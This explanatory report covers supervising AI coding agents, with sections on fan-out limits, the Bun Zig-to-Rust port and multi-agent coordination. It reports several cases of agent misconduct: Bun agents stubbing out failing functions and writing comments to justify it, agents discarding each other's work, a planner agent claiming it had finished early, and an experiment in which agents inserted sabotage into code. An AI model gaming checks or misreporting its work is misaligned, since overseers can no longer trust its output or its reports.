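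The company that doubled its output is the better evidence for a queue. Within a year, it had moved most first checks to AI, the overall delay had shrunk, and the available quality measures hadn't collapsed. Review before AI was also less thorough than its defenders sometimes suggest. People had reviewed 89% of pull requests but commented on only 39%. A reviewer can read carefully and approve without commenting, but careful reading becomes less likely when there are twice as many pull requests to approve.

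Clearing the queue doesn't show that human review had been useless, because the company's target counted merged pull requests, and bypassing slow reviewers helped meet it whether or not they were catching serious faults. He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate AI reviewers. Review also teaches developers how their colleagues' code works, and even an AI reviewer that finds every bug doesn't give them that knowledge, which they need when they later decide how to change the system.

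A firm could test whether human review still catches serious problems by sending a random sample of AI-approved pull requests to an experienced developer, counting the serious problems that only the developer finds, and repeating this with each new model. This would be cheaper than waiting for faults to surface. The company's own data can't replace the test because it didn't choose at random which changes people reviewed. If the count fell towards zero, routine human review would mostly add delay. Without such a test, firms seem likely to keep reducing human review because they notice the delay every day but not the harm from missed faults.

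AI reviewers could raise the number of releases, but even solving review completely would not address the result from the app marketplaces, where the extra apps attracted no additional use overall. If that is because developers are building things few people want, the lasting work for people would be finding out what is worth building, and faster review would do little to help.

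## One developer supervising many agents

At the company that doubled its output, developers with agents produced code faster than their colleagues could review it. A developer who runs several agents faces the same problem alone, because every agent's questions and finished work come back to that one person.

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly run several coding agents at once, half of them research interns. On average, they did 45% of their coding with several agent sessions open and 49% with one. Eight of them usually ran three sessions. One had sent small, separate issues to 20 agents in the cloud, but the most any of the others had run at once was eight. They usually started a second agent because they were waiting for the first. One person who ran five or six at a time said the waiting disappeared, because there was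 nearly always a question to answer or an agent to redirect.

### An hour with three agents

Before starting the agents, the developer splits the work so that no two agents edit the same files. Eleven of the 14 interviewees divided up the code or the tasks this way, and many gave each agent its own branch or copy of the codebase. One who let agents work on overlapping parts of a project spent longer reconciling their changes than it would have taken to do the tasks one after another. Some tasks can't run side by side. For example, tests for a data import's retries depend on how many retries the import allows, so one agent can't write them while another is still adding the retries.

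Each agent then needs a brief. Osmani (2026), in *Your AI coding agents need a manager*, recommends covering the intended outcome, the relevant code, the constraints, what to leave alone and how to verify the result. Such briefs are hard to write because developers tend to leave out what seems obvious to them. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the large technology company where the researchers worked. One developer described an agent that made an important technical decision and, hours later, made a different one elsewhere in the same project.

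While the agents run, the developer carries information between them. Seven of Long and colleagues' interviewees wrote decisions and results to text files, which they read themselves and gave to the next session. One used a standard handover containing the specification, the previous state, the plan and the work done. Files save the developer from explaining everything again, but somebody still has to notice when one agent's findings are relevant to another's work. Agents can do some of this by reading one another's files, though few of these developers seem to have relied on it.

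The developer also has to remember where each agent stands. Ten interviewees arranged their screens to show every session at a glance, but still missed updates when they turned away. They were most likely to miss questions and error reports, which need an immediate response. An agent with an unanswered question may do nothing until somebody notices. One interviewee came back to a session and could not remember, or even find, what they had asked for.

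Then the developer checks the results. People interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found agents' code slow to read because they hadn't written it, and one spent a long time working out the code just to change a font size. When they asked an agent to fix a fault, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. They could then merge the work if it still fitted with what the other agents had done in the meantime.

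Developers usually notice the time they lose to idle agents, repeated reviews and merge conflicts. They are less likely to notice losing their understanding of the code, because the code can still be merged and working.

### Fan-out

Researchers worked on this problem with robots two decades ago. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood calculated how many robots one person can control by dividing the time a robot stays usefully active after a command by the time the person spends interacting with it.

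Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used a slightly different version that is easier to apply to coding agents. They start from neglect time, which is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long the person needs to bring it back up. Fan-out is one plus the ratio of neglect time to interaction time. For agents, this becomes

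fan-out = (unattended run time + attention time) / attention time

If an agent runs for 30 minutes unattended and then needs 10 minutes of attention, the fan-out is (30 + 10)/10 = 4. The developer spends 10 minutes on each agent in turn and gets back to the first just as it finishes. While the developer deals with one agent, the other three are running. Olsen and Wood's formula gives three because it counts only the time an agent is active, and this agent stops while the developer checks its work.

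If the developer also needs five minutes to remember what each agent was doing, attention time rises to 15 minutes and fan-out falls to (30 + 15)/15 = 3. Switching has this large an effect because the developer spends those five minutes again for every agent in every round.

Olsen and Wood expected attention time to grow with the number of robots, since a person would have more to monitor and more situations to recall. Their experiments, in which volunteers guided simulated robots through a maze, gave some support for this. People could keep more robots active when the robots moved more slowly. For one type of robot, they kept an average of 1.6 active at the highest speed and 4.4 at the lowest, and the estimated attention per robot was almost 40% higher with the larger number of robots.

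Crandall and colleagues present their formula as an upper bound for robots that don't depend on one another, and it assumes that the person turns to each robot exactly when needed. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added waiting times to a simulation of one person supervising several drones, and the predicted number of drones fell by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from lost situation awareness, meaning the operator no longer knew what was happening to each drone. The number fell by 36% even in a highly automated system where the operator stepped in only for exceptions, which is the "on the loop" arrangement that Thoughtworks recommends for coding agents. If the same reduction applied to agents, a limit of four agents would fall to two or three.

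Running as many agents as the formula allows may also be unwise. Simulations by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo suggest that operators may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity.

Fan-out also depends on what performance is acceptable. A person who tolerates worse results can leave a robot alone for longer, and a developer who tolerates more faults can check each agent's work less. The number of agents someone manages therefore means little unless we also know how good the merged code is.

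### When runs last eight hours

As agents take on longer tasks, fan-out depends mostly on whether longer runs also take longer to check.

| Unattended run | Attention per run | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 3 |
| 8 hours | 10 minutes | 49 |
| 8 hours | 40 minutes | 13 |
| 8 hours | 2 hours 40 minutes | 4 |

If checking still takes ten minutes after an eight-hour run, one developer can supervise 49 agents, but would spend the whole working day on ten-minute checks. If checking takes a third of the run time, as it did with the 30-minute runs, fan-out stays at four however long the agents run. If checking time grows with the square root of run time, an eight-hour run, which is 16 times as long as a 30-minute run, takes four times as long to check, and fan-out is 13.

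The coordination argument depends largely on how checking time grows with run time. If checking takes a third of the run time, an hour of checking covers three hours of agent work, so a company that wants hundreds of agents has to hire many supervisors or stop supervising closely. If checking always takes ten minutes, an hour of checking covers 48 hours of agent work when each run lasts eight hours, and there is much less reason to remove the person.

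There seems to be no direct measurement of how checking time grows with the length of a run, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Olsen and Wood's maze experiments are the most encouraging. Eight people raced to find ten targets with up to 18 robots. They kept about 1.5 robots active on average when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and about 5.1 when the robots could plan a route around nearby obstacles. The route-planning robots also stayed active more than three times as long after each command, but the estimated attention per robot hardly changed. A fan-out of 49 would come about in the same way. But the volunteers didn't have to check the robots' work, because a robot that touched a target had plainly succeeded.

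Code needs checking, and people read it slowly. Long and colleagues cite estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At these rates, reading the code would take 3.5 to 10 times as long as writing it, and fan-out would be 1.1 to 1.3. That is too low for most runs, since agents also spend time reading files and running tests, and rewrite some of their own code before anyone sees it. But if the estimates are roughly right, developers who keep three agents busy probably don't read everything the agents produce.

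How long a check takes also depends on what the run returns. An agent might spend eight hours finding the cause of a crash and return a three-line fix that a developer could check in minutes. Another might spend eight hours building a payment system, leaving the developer thousands of lines and many decisions to check. As runs get longer, checking time would stay nearly constant for searches and grow roughly in proportion to run length for construction projects. If longer projects also need more rounds of correction, and the developer rereads everything after each round, checking time could grow faster than run length, and fan-out would fall as runs got longer.

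Long runs can also go wrong in ways that short ones don't. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees said in mid-2025 that after 30 minutes or an hour an agent would start doing things nobody had asked for. Newer agents can work alone for much longer, so this probably happens later in a run now.

The interviews can't settle the question because the developers interviewed mostly gave agents small tasks, partly to make the results easier to check. Splitting a task shortens both the agent's unattended run and the developer's check, so it raises fan-out only if checking time falls proportionally more than run time.

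### Checking without reading everything

Developers can always make checking quicker by checking less, and Dhanorkar and colleagues found four ways they did this. They approved the agent's plan and assumed the work followed it. They treated passing tests as proof the code was correct. They skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd. When they were working with an unfamiliar library or language, they trusted the agent. One developer released a feature written in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit".

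Others were much stricter. One developer read and approved every line of any code that belonged to a larger system, because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how it worked. The same people were often careful with shared systems but relaxed about prototypes, which seems reasonable, since a faulty prototype does little harm.

The best case for reading less code came from a developer who wanted people to take full responsibility for the tests instead. If the tests covered everything the product should do, nobody would need to look at the code, and agents could rewrite it whenever the requirements changed. Checking time would then depend on how much the software has to do rather than how long the agent worked. But people would need to know all their requirements in advance to write complete tests, and they often don't.

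Developers can also miss a lot in a quick check. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that an agent had inserted into their code. Even with an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. Ordinary bugs may be easier to find because nobody is trying to hide them, but if developers accept code despite explicit warnings, their approval is weak evidence that the code is safe.

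Developers are aware of the risk. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 people who use coding agents, nearly all of whom had programmed for at least eight years. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their understanding of the codebase. But 11 wanted the agent to consult them only at key milestones, and two more only when something risky or unexpected happened. These preferences are compatible with the worries, since a few well-chosen questions could be better than constant interruptions. However, developers who see the work only at milestones will have to work harder to understand what happened in between.

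Losing understanding also slows later supervision. A developer who no longer knows how the system works needs longer to brief the next agent and judge its work, so attention time rises and fan-out falls. Merging a lot of unread code in one hour may therefore make the developer less productive over the following month, and a one-hour measurement of fan-out would not include that slowdown.

### The orchestration tax

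In May 2026 Osmani, an engineer who writes about programming with AI, called these costs the "orchestration tax", a term he credits to a fellow panellist at a Google conference. *The Orchestration Tax is You* (Osmani, 2026) compares the developer to a program that can start many threads but has a lock that lets only one run at a time. The developer can start another agent with a sentence, but any work that needs real understanding of the system has to wait for the one person who has it, so adding agents only lengthens the queue.

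By this reasoning, the number of agents should match the rate at which the developer can properly review their work. Osmani puts that number in the low single digits for most people. He also recommends reviewing several agents' work together, which saves switching time but leaves finished agents idle. Idle time matters less for software agents than for robots, because an idle software agent costs almost nothing and the developer's attention is scarcer.

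Other practitioners report somewhat higher numbers. Superset, which sells software for running agents, says in *managing coding agents in parallel* that its staff can reliably manage five to seven. In January Osmani himself was running four or five agents in the background on simpler work and closely following another three to five sessions. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, ran five sessions on his own machine and five to ten more in a browser, which Osmani calls an extreme.

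These are counts of open sessions, which can exceed the number a person keeps usefully busy. Superset's staff also report that most of their agents spend more time waiting for review than working. If a developer with five to seven agents is fully occupied and the agents still wait that long, the fan-out formula implies that the developer can keep no more than about three or four of them busy. That fits the three sessions typical at Microsoft. It also helps explain how Osmani could run about eight agents while recommending fewer, since background agents on simple tasks need him only at the end.

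### Tools that track agents

The limit may come from poor tools. Developers in 2026 were watching terminal windows for a spinner to stop, which software can easily do for them. The interface alone made a difference in Olsen and Wood's robot experiments, where a smaller display that required scrolling reduced the number of planning robots people kept active from 5.1 to 4.0.

Long and colleagues tested this reply with ParallelPilot, software that runs on top of existing coding agents. It works out which tasks depend on one another or would edit the same files, and proposes an order for them. It also logs each session and flags on a dashboard any agents that have finished, stalled or asked a question. In August 2026, 16 developers, nearly all fairly new to running several agents, did one small project with ParallelPilot and another without it. Each project had six tickets and a 20-minute limit.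 Long and colleagues varied which project was done with ParallelPilot and whether it came first or second, so that neither would explain the result.

| Average per developer | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets finished, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
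| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions redirected the agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

With the tool, developers finished 63% more tickets per minute and ran about one more agent at their peak. In the worked example, removing the five minutes of switching time also adds one agent, from three to four. The number of agents rose by only about 41%, so the rest of the gain probably came from better plans and from agents waiting less. The tool may be somewhat better than these figures suggest, because most developers who used it first kept some habits they had picked up from it, such as asking about file conflicts, when they worked without it.

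Participants' sense of control and ability to redirect an agent barely changed, and both differences were well within chance. Nine of the 16 saw no difference in how easy it was to verify the agents' output. Long and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that tools can reduce the work of tracking and switching, but it didn't require anyone to review code or merge changes, and that checking would decide whether fan-out can reach 49.

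Some developers also felt that the tool reduced their understanding. Two explained that checking each session in turn had refreshed their memory of what each agent was doing. The dashboard made this unnecessary, which one described as "giving up my internal representation". Thoughtworks' remedies involve the same conflict between saving attention and understanding the system. These are a few people's impressions after 20 minutes with unfamiliar projects, but the effect could well be stronger over months on a codebase they have to maintain.

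### Agents that ask less and check one another

Software can also reduce attention time by deciding when to involve the developer. Shukla and colleagues built Hedwig, a coding agent that learns when to ask from the developer's past decisions. Strict rules, such as never writing to a particular folder, always apply. Otherwise, a statistical model estimates whether to ask from factors such as the size of the change, its security risk and how often the developer has approved or refused similar ones. After several approvals in one part of the code, Hedwig asks less often there.

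Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small tasks with simulated developers, one cautious and one permissive, and used an AI model to judge which of 11 changes needed a question. For the cautious developer, Hedwig asked about all four changes that needed it and two that didn't. Claude Code, which was given the same preferences as written instructions, asked about two of the four and no others. For the permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none.

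Hedwig was better at catching important changes but would have interrupted people more in both cases, so the test doesn't show that it would raise fan-out. Hedwig also learns from developers' approvals. It records how carefully they review changes, but if a tired developer approves risky ones without checking them properly, it could still learn to stop flagging them for review.

Superset has a more ambitious plan for each of its developers to manage 100 agents by the end of 2026. An agent would send its work to five review agents, each looking for a different class of problem, and another agent would combine their findings. Agents would also test the software in a browser and prepare a short summary, so that the developer only has to give final approval. They could also start work on their own when a build fails or a ticket arrives, because having to write 100 task briefs a day would otherwise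 limit how many agents a developer could manage.

By the formula, a developer supervising 100 agents on eight-hour runs can give each run just under five minutes of attention, including the time needed to recall the task. That seems achievable only if the review agents find nearly everything the developer would have found, and neither Long and colleagues nor Shukla and colleagues tested whether they do. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues already gave two different agents the same prompt and trusted the answer more when they agreed. This helps only if the two agents tend to make different mistakes, and the same is true when one agent reviews another's code.

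## The Bun rewrite and other projects run mostly by agents

Developers at Microsoft typically ran three agents at a time. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes running about 64 in May 2026 and merging more than a million lines of their code after 11 days. Nobody can read that much code carefully in that time. An existing set of automated tests did most of the checking, so the project is unusually good evidence of how far tests can replace human code review.

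Bun runs JavaScript programs, installs packages, bundles code and runs tests. People download it about 22 million times a month, and Anthropic's Claude Code runs on it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, who used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model for much of the rewrite. So he had reasons to present the rewrite as a success, although the code is public and outsiders have checked some of his claims.

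### From Zig to Rust in 11 days

Sumner wrote Bun in Zig, a programming language in which the programmer releases memory manually. JavaScript releases memory automatically, and mixing the two approaches kept producing leaks and crashes. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to translate it, working on nothing else, so he would never have done it by hand.

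Sumner first talked with Claude for about three hours on how to express each Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then worked out when the program should release each piece of memory and recorded the answers in a table. He read both documents and tried the method on three files before giving the agents all 1,448.

The work ran as about 50 workflows, most of them loops in which one agent did a task, two others looked for faults in the result, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and were instructed to assume the code was wrong. They caught real faults this way, such as code that released memory while another part of the program was still using it.

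At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked yet. The compiler later reported about 16,000 errors, which became the agents' task list, sorted by component. The agents then worked from failing tests in the same way. When the full test suite first ran on Bun's build servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 failed. On 14 May every test passed on all six platforms, and Sumner merged the code. The model usage would have cost an outside customer about $165,000.

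### What the engineer still did

A focused person would need 420 to 840 hours to read a million lines at the speeds Long and colleagues cite, but 11 days contain only 264 hours. Sumner compared a lot of the new code with the original, but for most of the 11 days he watched what the loops produced and changed their instructions when something went wrong.

Within two minutes of the start of the full run, agents working in the same folder began interfering with each other's changes. One ran a command that shelved everybody's unfinished changes, another restored shelved changes, and another discarded all changes in the folder. Sumner banned such commands and divided the agents among four copies of the code. Later, agents told to make the code compile replaced the failing functions with empty ones and wrote long comments defending these workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any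 workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and within a few hours the agents had stopped doing this.

This explains how one person could supervise so many agents. Changing the instructions takes Sumner the same time whether the change applies to four agents or 64, whereas the fan-out formula assumes each agent needs its own share of the person's attention. Supervising agents this way works only when they have nearly the same job, as they did here. Someone running 64 agents on 64 unrelated features would have to correct each one separately.

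Before merging, Sumner also confirmed that the tests were really running and tried a number of commands himself.

### What the tests missed

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why tests that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be enough to approve a million lines that nobody had reviewed. The question is a good one, even though Kelley's relationship with Bun had broken down before the rewrite and "unreviewed" is unfair, since agents reviewed every line and Sumner read many of them.

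Bun's tests and the Rust compiler both checked the port. The tests make more than a million comparisons between what the program does and what it should do, but they can easily miss memory faults that appear only under rare timing. The compiler finds many of those faults but doesn't check whether Bun does what it should. It can also miss memory faults, because about 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler relaxes some of its rules.

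Neither check covers behaviour that the Zig version got right but no test exercised. By July Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but works differently. For example, a line that checks an assumption always runs in Zig, but the Rust compiler dropped one such line from release builds, along with an update inside it that Bun's development server needed. A reviewer comparing the two versions would see a match. In another case an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048, with a comment that a later phase would replace it. It was never replaced, and some large projects crashed.

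Nineteen faults is few for a million lines, but that number includes only the faults found by then. Critics cited in Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* say some tests were changed so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted any tests, but that doesn't fully answer the critics, since a test can be weakened without being deleted.

Outside evidence is more favourable. When Prisma, a company that hosts applications, ran the same script on both versions, memory use on the old version grew until the system killed the program, while on the new one it stayed flat. Claude Code switched to the Rust version in June, and Willison confirmed in July that his copy was using it.

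The stable release took much longer than the port. *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), the release announcement, appeared on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. The release also contained many new features, so the port may not explain the delay. Shortly before the release, Piirainen counted more than 5,000 open pull requests in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. In the previous month, the project's bot had made 15,800 commits and Sumner had made 790. Bun may now be building up the same kind of review queue as companies whose agents write new features, because ordinary development has no old version to test against.

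### How agents share work

Once a person stops passing information between agents, the agents need another way to stay consistent. The makers of the Cursor editor tried several while their agents built a web browser from scratch. Lin describes these attempts in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* and later in *Towards self-driving codebases*.

| Design | Result |
|---|---|
| Equal agents claim tasks in one shared file, which only one agent can lock at a time | 20 agents produced as much as two or three |
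| The same file without a lock; an agent's update fails if the file has changed since it last looked | Less waiting, but agents chose small, safe changes and avoided hard problems |
| One agent plans, another hands out the tasks, and a judge decides whether to continue | The slowest worker held up everyone, and the plan couldn't change midway |
| One agent plans and hands out tasks continuously | It did work itself, started too few tasks and claimed to have finished early |
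| One agent checks and merges everything | Hundreds of workers waited for it |
| Planners create sub-planners, and workers use their own copies of the code | Ran for a week without intervention, at a peak of about 1,000 commits an hour |

In the final design, workers don't communicate with one another. When a worker finishes its task, it sends a report, including any concerns or discoveries, to the planner that assigned the task. Most runs peaked at several hundred agents, though Lin told Willison that the week-long run had about 2,000 working at once.

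Locks worked in a project that Carlini, who works at Anthropic, describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. The project used 16 agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model, with no planner. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after it, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system made the second choose another. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel. The locks probably worked because each covered one task. An agent that forgot to release its lock held up only that task, whereas Cursor's agents all waited for the same file.

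Carlini's agents had a different coordination problem. When there were hundreds of separate failing tests, each agent could pick its own. Building the Linux kernel was a single job, so all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini split the job by having GCC, an established compiler, build most of the kernel while the agents' compiler built a random selection of files. If the kernel then failed, the agents' compiler had built some of those files incorrectly, and each agent could look for bugs in different files.

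An OpenAI team took a third approach and kept everything its agents needed in written documents alongside the code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how three engineers, later seven, built an internal product of about a million lines in five months without writing any code by hand. They first put all the guidance in one large file, but it left agents less room for the task and quickly went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that directs agents to more detailed documents, which automatic checks keep current. Agents can't see a decision made only in a chat thread, so engineers have to write it down in these documents.

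Agents also compete for hardware. Sumner couldn't give each of his agents a separate copy of Bun because the copies would have filled the disk, and at Cursor hundreds of agents compiling at once slowed the whole group.

### Why planners help

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave the standard explanation of why adding people to a software project can slow it down. If each of n workers has to coordinate with every other, the number of channels is

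n(n − 1)/2

because each worker has n − 1 others to talk to, and this counts every pair twice. Fifty equal workers have 50 × 49/2 = 1,225 channels. If one of the 50 is a planner and the others communicate only with it, there are 49.

The calculation applies to agents as much as to people. Agents read and write much faster, so each exchange takes less time, but every message an agent reads uses some of the limited amount of text it can work with at once. If all 49 channels run to one agent, that agent can become a bottleneck, as happened at Cursor to the agent that checked and merged the other agents' work.

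Sub-planners fix this without adding channels. If one planner directs seven sub-planners and each of those directs six workers, there are still 50 agents and 49 channels, but no agent has more than seven channels.

The drawback is that workers who need each other's discoveries get them late or not at all. Sumner's port avoided most of this problem because the old code already determined how the parts fit together. In a new product the parts are still changing, and two workers can make incompatible choices long before a planner notices.

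### Do errors compound?

A common objection to leaving agents alone for long is that small errors multiply, which is true if nothing catches them along the way. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time gets 20 steps in a row right only 0.95^20 ≈ 36% of the time.

Suppose instead that a perfect check follows every step and the agent gets three independent tries at each one. A step fails only if all three tries fail, and the probability of that is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. The chance of getting all 20 steps right is then 0.999875^20, about 99.75%.

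Real checks miss some errors, and those errors go through because nothing prompts another try. The table keeps the three tries and varies the quality of the check.

| Share of errors the check misses | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
|---|---|
| 100% (no useful check) | 36% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 20% | 81% |
| 5% | 95% |
| 0% | 99.75% |

More tries would hardly change these figures. If the check misses a fifth of errors, the chance is 81% even with unlimited tries. Better checking matters far more than extra tries, which is why Carlini says that the verifier has to be "nearly perfect". He put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' working environment.

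The tries also have to be independent. If the model fails on the same 5% of steps every time, retrying doesn't help, and the chance of success falls back to 36% even with a perfect check, although the check would still detect the failure. Carlini had this problem too. The agents never managed to write one small component that Linux needs to start on ordinary PCs, so their compiler uses GCC for that part.

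In another respect the calculation is too pessimistic, because it treats every uncaught error as permanent. Later checks can still catch errors, provided they happen before anyone relies on the code. Lin at first required every change to be fully correct before an agent could submit it, so a single typo could halt the whole group as many agents abandoned their own tasks to fix it. When Lin allowed small errors in for other agents to fix soon afterwards, the number of errors stayed low and steady, though Lin thinks such a system needs a cleanup before release. Sumner's port also went through days when nothing compiled.

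The errors that accumulate are those no check detects. OpenAI's agents copied patterns they found in the code, including poor ones, and Lopopolo's team spent every Friday cleaning up the result. When this took too much time, the engineers wrote their standards down as rules, and agents now scan for violations and propose repairs. A person can review most of these repairs in under a minute. But someone had to notice the poor patterns before anyone could write rules against them.

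### Why a port is the easy case

In these projects, people were least involved where an independent standard of correctness already existed. Sumner had the old program and its tests, and Carlini had compiler test suites and GCC. Lopopolo's engineers were building something new, and as their agents produced more code, human testing became the bottleneck. The engineers then let agents start the application, take screenshots and read its logs, and left most code review to agents. But people still decided what to build next, turned users' feedback into conditions that the agents' work had to meet, and judged the outcome.

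The amount of human time differed accordingly. Sumner supervised about a million lines in 11 days, while a similar amount of code took Lopopolo's team at least 15 engineer-months. Sumner's newer model explains some of that difference, and lines of code are a crude measure. But the OpenAI engineers spent much of their time working out and explaining what the software should do, and a port needs almost none of that work.

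It also helped that Bun's tests were in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they could run unchanged against the Rust version, and that the work was already divided into 1,448 files. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists what anyone repeating the rewrite would need: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot on model usage without knowing how well it will work. Many companies would like to translate old systems, but the systems that most need it often have poor tests.

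Verification by tests still depends on human work, but people do that work earlier. People had been deciding for years what Bun should do, and the tests recorded many of those decisions. Agents can write tests too, but if nobody has decided what the software should do, those tests only record the agents' guesses.

None of these projects ran the same agents without a person for comparison, so it is unclear exactly how much the person added. Sumner's corrections suggest that he added a lot, since agents that discard each other's work or write empty functions would not have finished. But most of his corrections concerned how the agents worked, and a supervising agent could plausibly learn to make them. Piirainen quotes him saying in August that most of Bun's pull requests now come from Claude prompting Claude, whereas six months earlier people had done the prompting. Cursor's agents ran for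 a week without help, but the browser they produced was a research project with known imperfections, and according to the Lin account, several of its faults came from the original instructions. For instance, an early version had a design that could never have grown into a full browser.

The compiler developer Chris Lattner made a similar distinction after reviewing Carlini's compiler. According to the summary of his review in Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), rewriting and translation are becoming work for AI, while design and stewardship matter more. Ports of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have already had trouble with stewardship. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, noted in November that it had gained a little over 200 bug fixes in about three weeks and that none of the new Rust versions had them. Willison quotes him asking whether the copies will keep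 up. Agents could probably translate each fix as it appears, but a port that only follows the original still depends on the original's maintainers, and a port that replaces it needs somebody to decide which new bug reports matter.

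## Agents given whole research projects

Sumner's agents could compare their port with the old program and its tests. Research projects often have no such standard, because researchers have to work out what counts as a good answer while looking for one. If people stay involved because their judgement is needed, agents working alone should struggle most with such projects.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results as if reviewing them for a conference.

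### Two unpublished papers

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models take on and how far developers can control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model that works with tables no longer resembles the data the model was built for. Each agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, processors for running experiments, and access to the web. The agents could also ask several AI reviewing tools for criticism.

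The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, to extend the deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable rewrite. In a survey beforehand, nine of 11 collaborators said they expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The authors still rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents' literature reviews impressed them, and they said the first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and replaced them with less ambitious ones when the tests failed. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent gave up on six approaches within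 14 hours and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

The agents received AI reviews that raised many of the faults the human experts later raised, and their own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The AI reviews mixed serious faults with trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. Neither agent started over, although each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

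A supervisor might have needed only a few minutes on the second day to point out that the data were too artificial to settle anything. That would be a large contribution, but Kirgis and colleagues didn't run a supervised version, so nobody knows how much it would have helped.

### How much two rejections prove

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table-data project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's own software for agents, in case their choice of model or software explained the failures. The new agent improved on the first by finding a dataset in which the data had really changed. But its experiments were again too small, and Kirgis and colleagues judged that it contributed nothing new. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way from the first agent, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving itself only a few hundred dollars for writing.

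That makes five runs on two questions, including two pilots in which the model didn't use extended reasoning. Before the experiment, the collaborators' median estimate was that an agent had a 30% chance of producing a paper that reviewers would at least weakly accept. An agent with that chance would fail twice in a row about half the time (0.7² = 49%), so the two rejections alone are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. The reasons for the rejections are better evidence, because the same faults appeared in every run.

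The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this and have released the reviews and much of the agents' work so that others can judge. The experiment required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had failed, which may have pushed one agent towards its negative result. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

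### The same model with a score to improve

Opus 4.8 did much better on research in which a program could score every attempt. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used it to build agents that reduce unwanted behaviour in other AI models. They chose ten behaviours, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. In each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, and received a score from a separate program.

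The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour a method closes:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model behaves well in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to 100% (0.3/0.6). Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another scores √(0.9 × 0.1) = 30%, although the ordinary average is 50%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero, so agents can't do well by improving one benchmark and ignoring the rest. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

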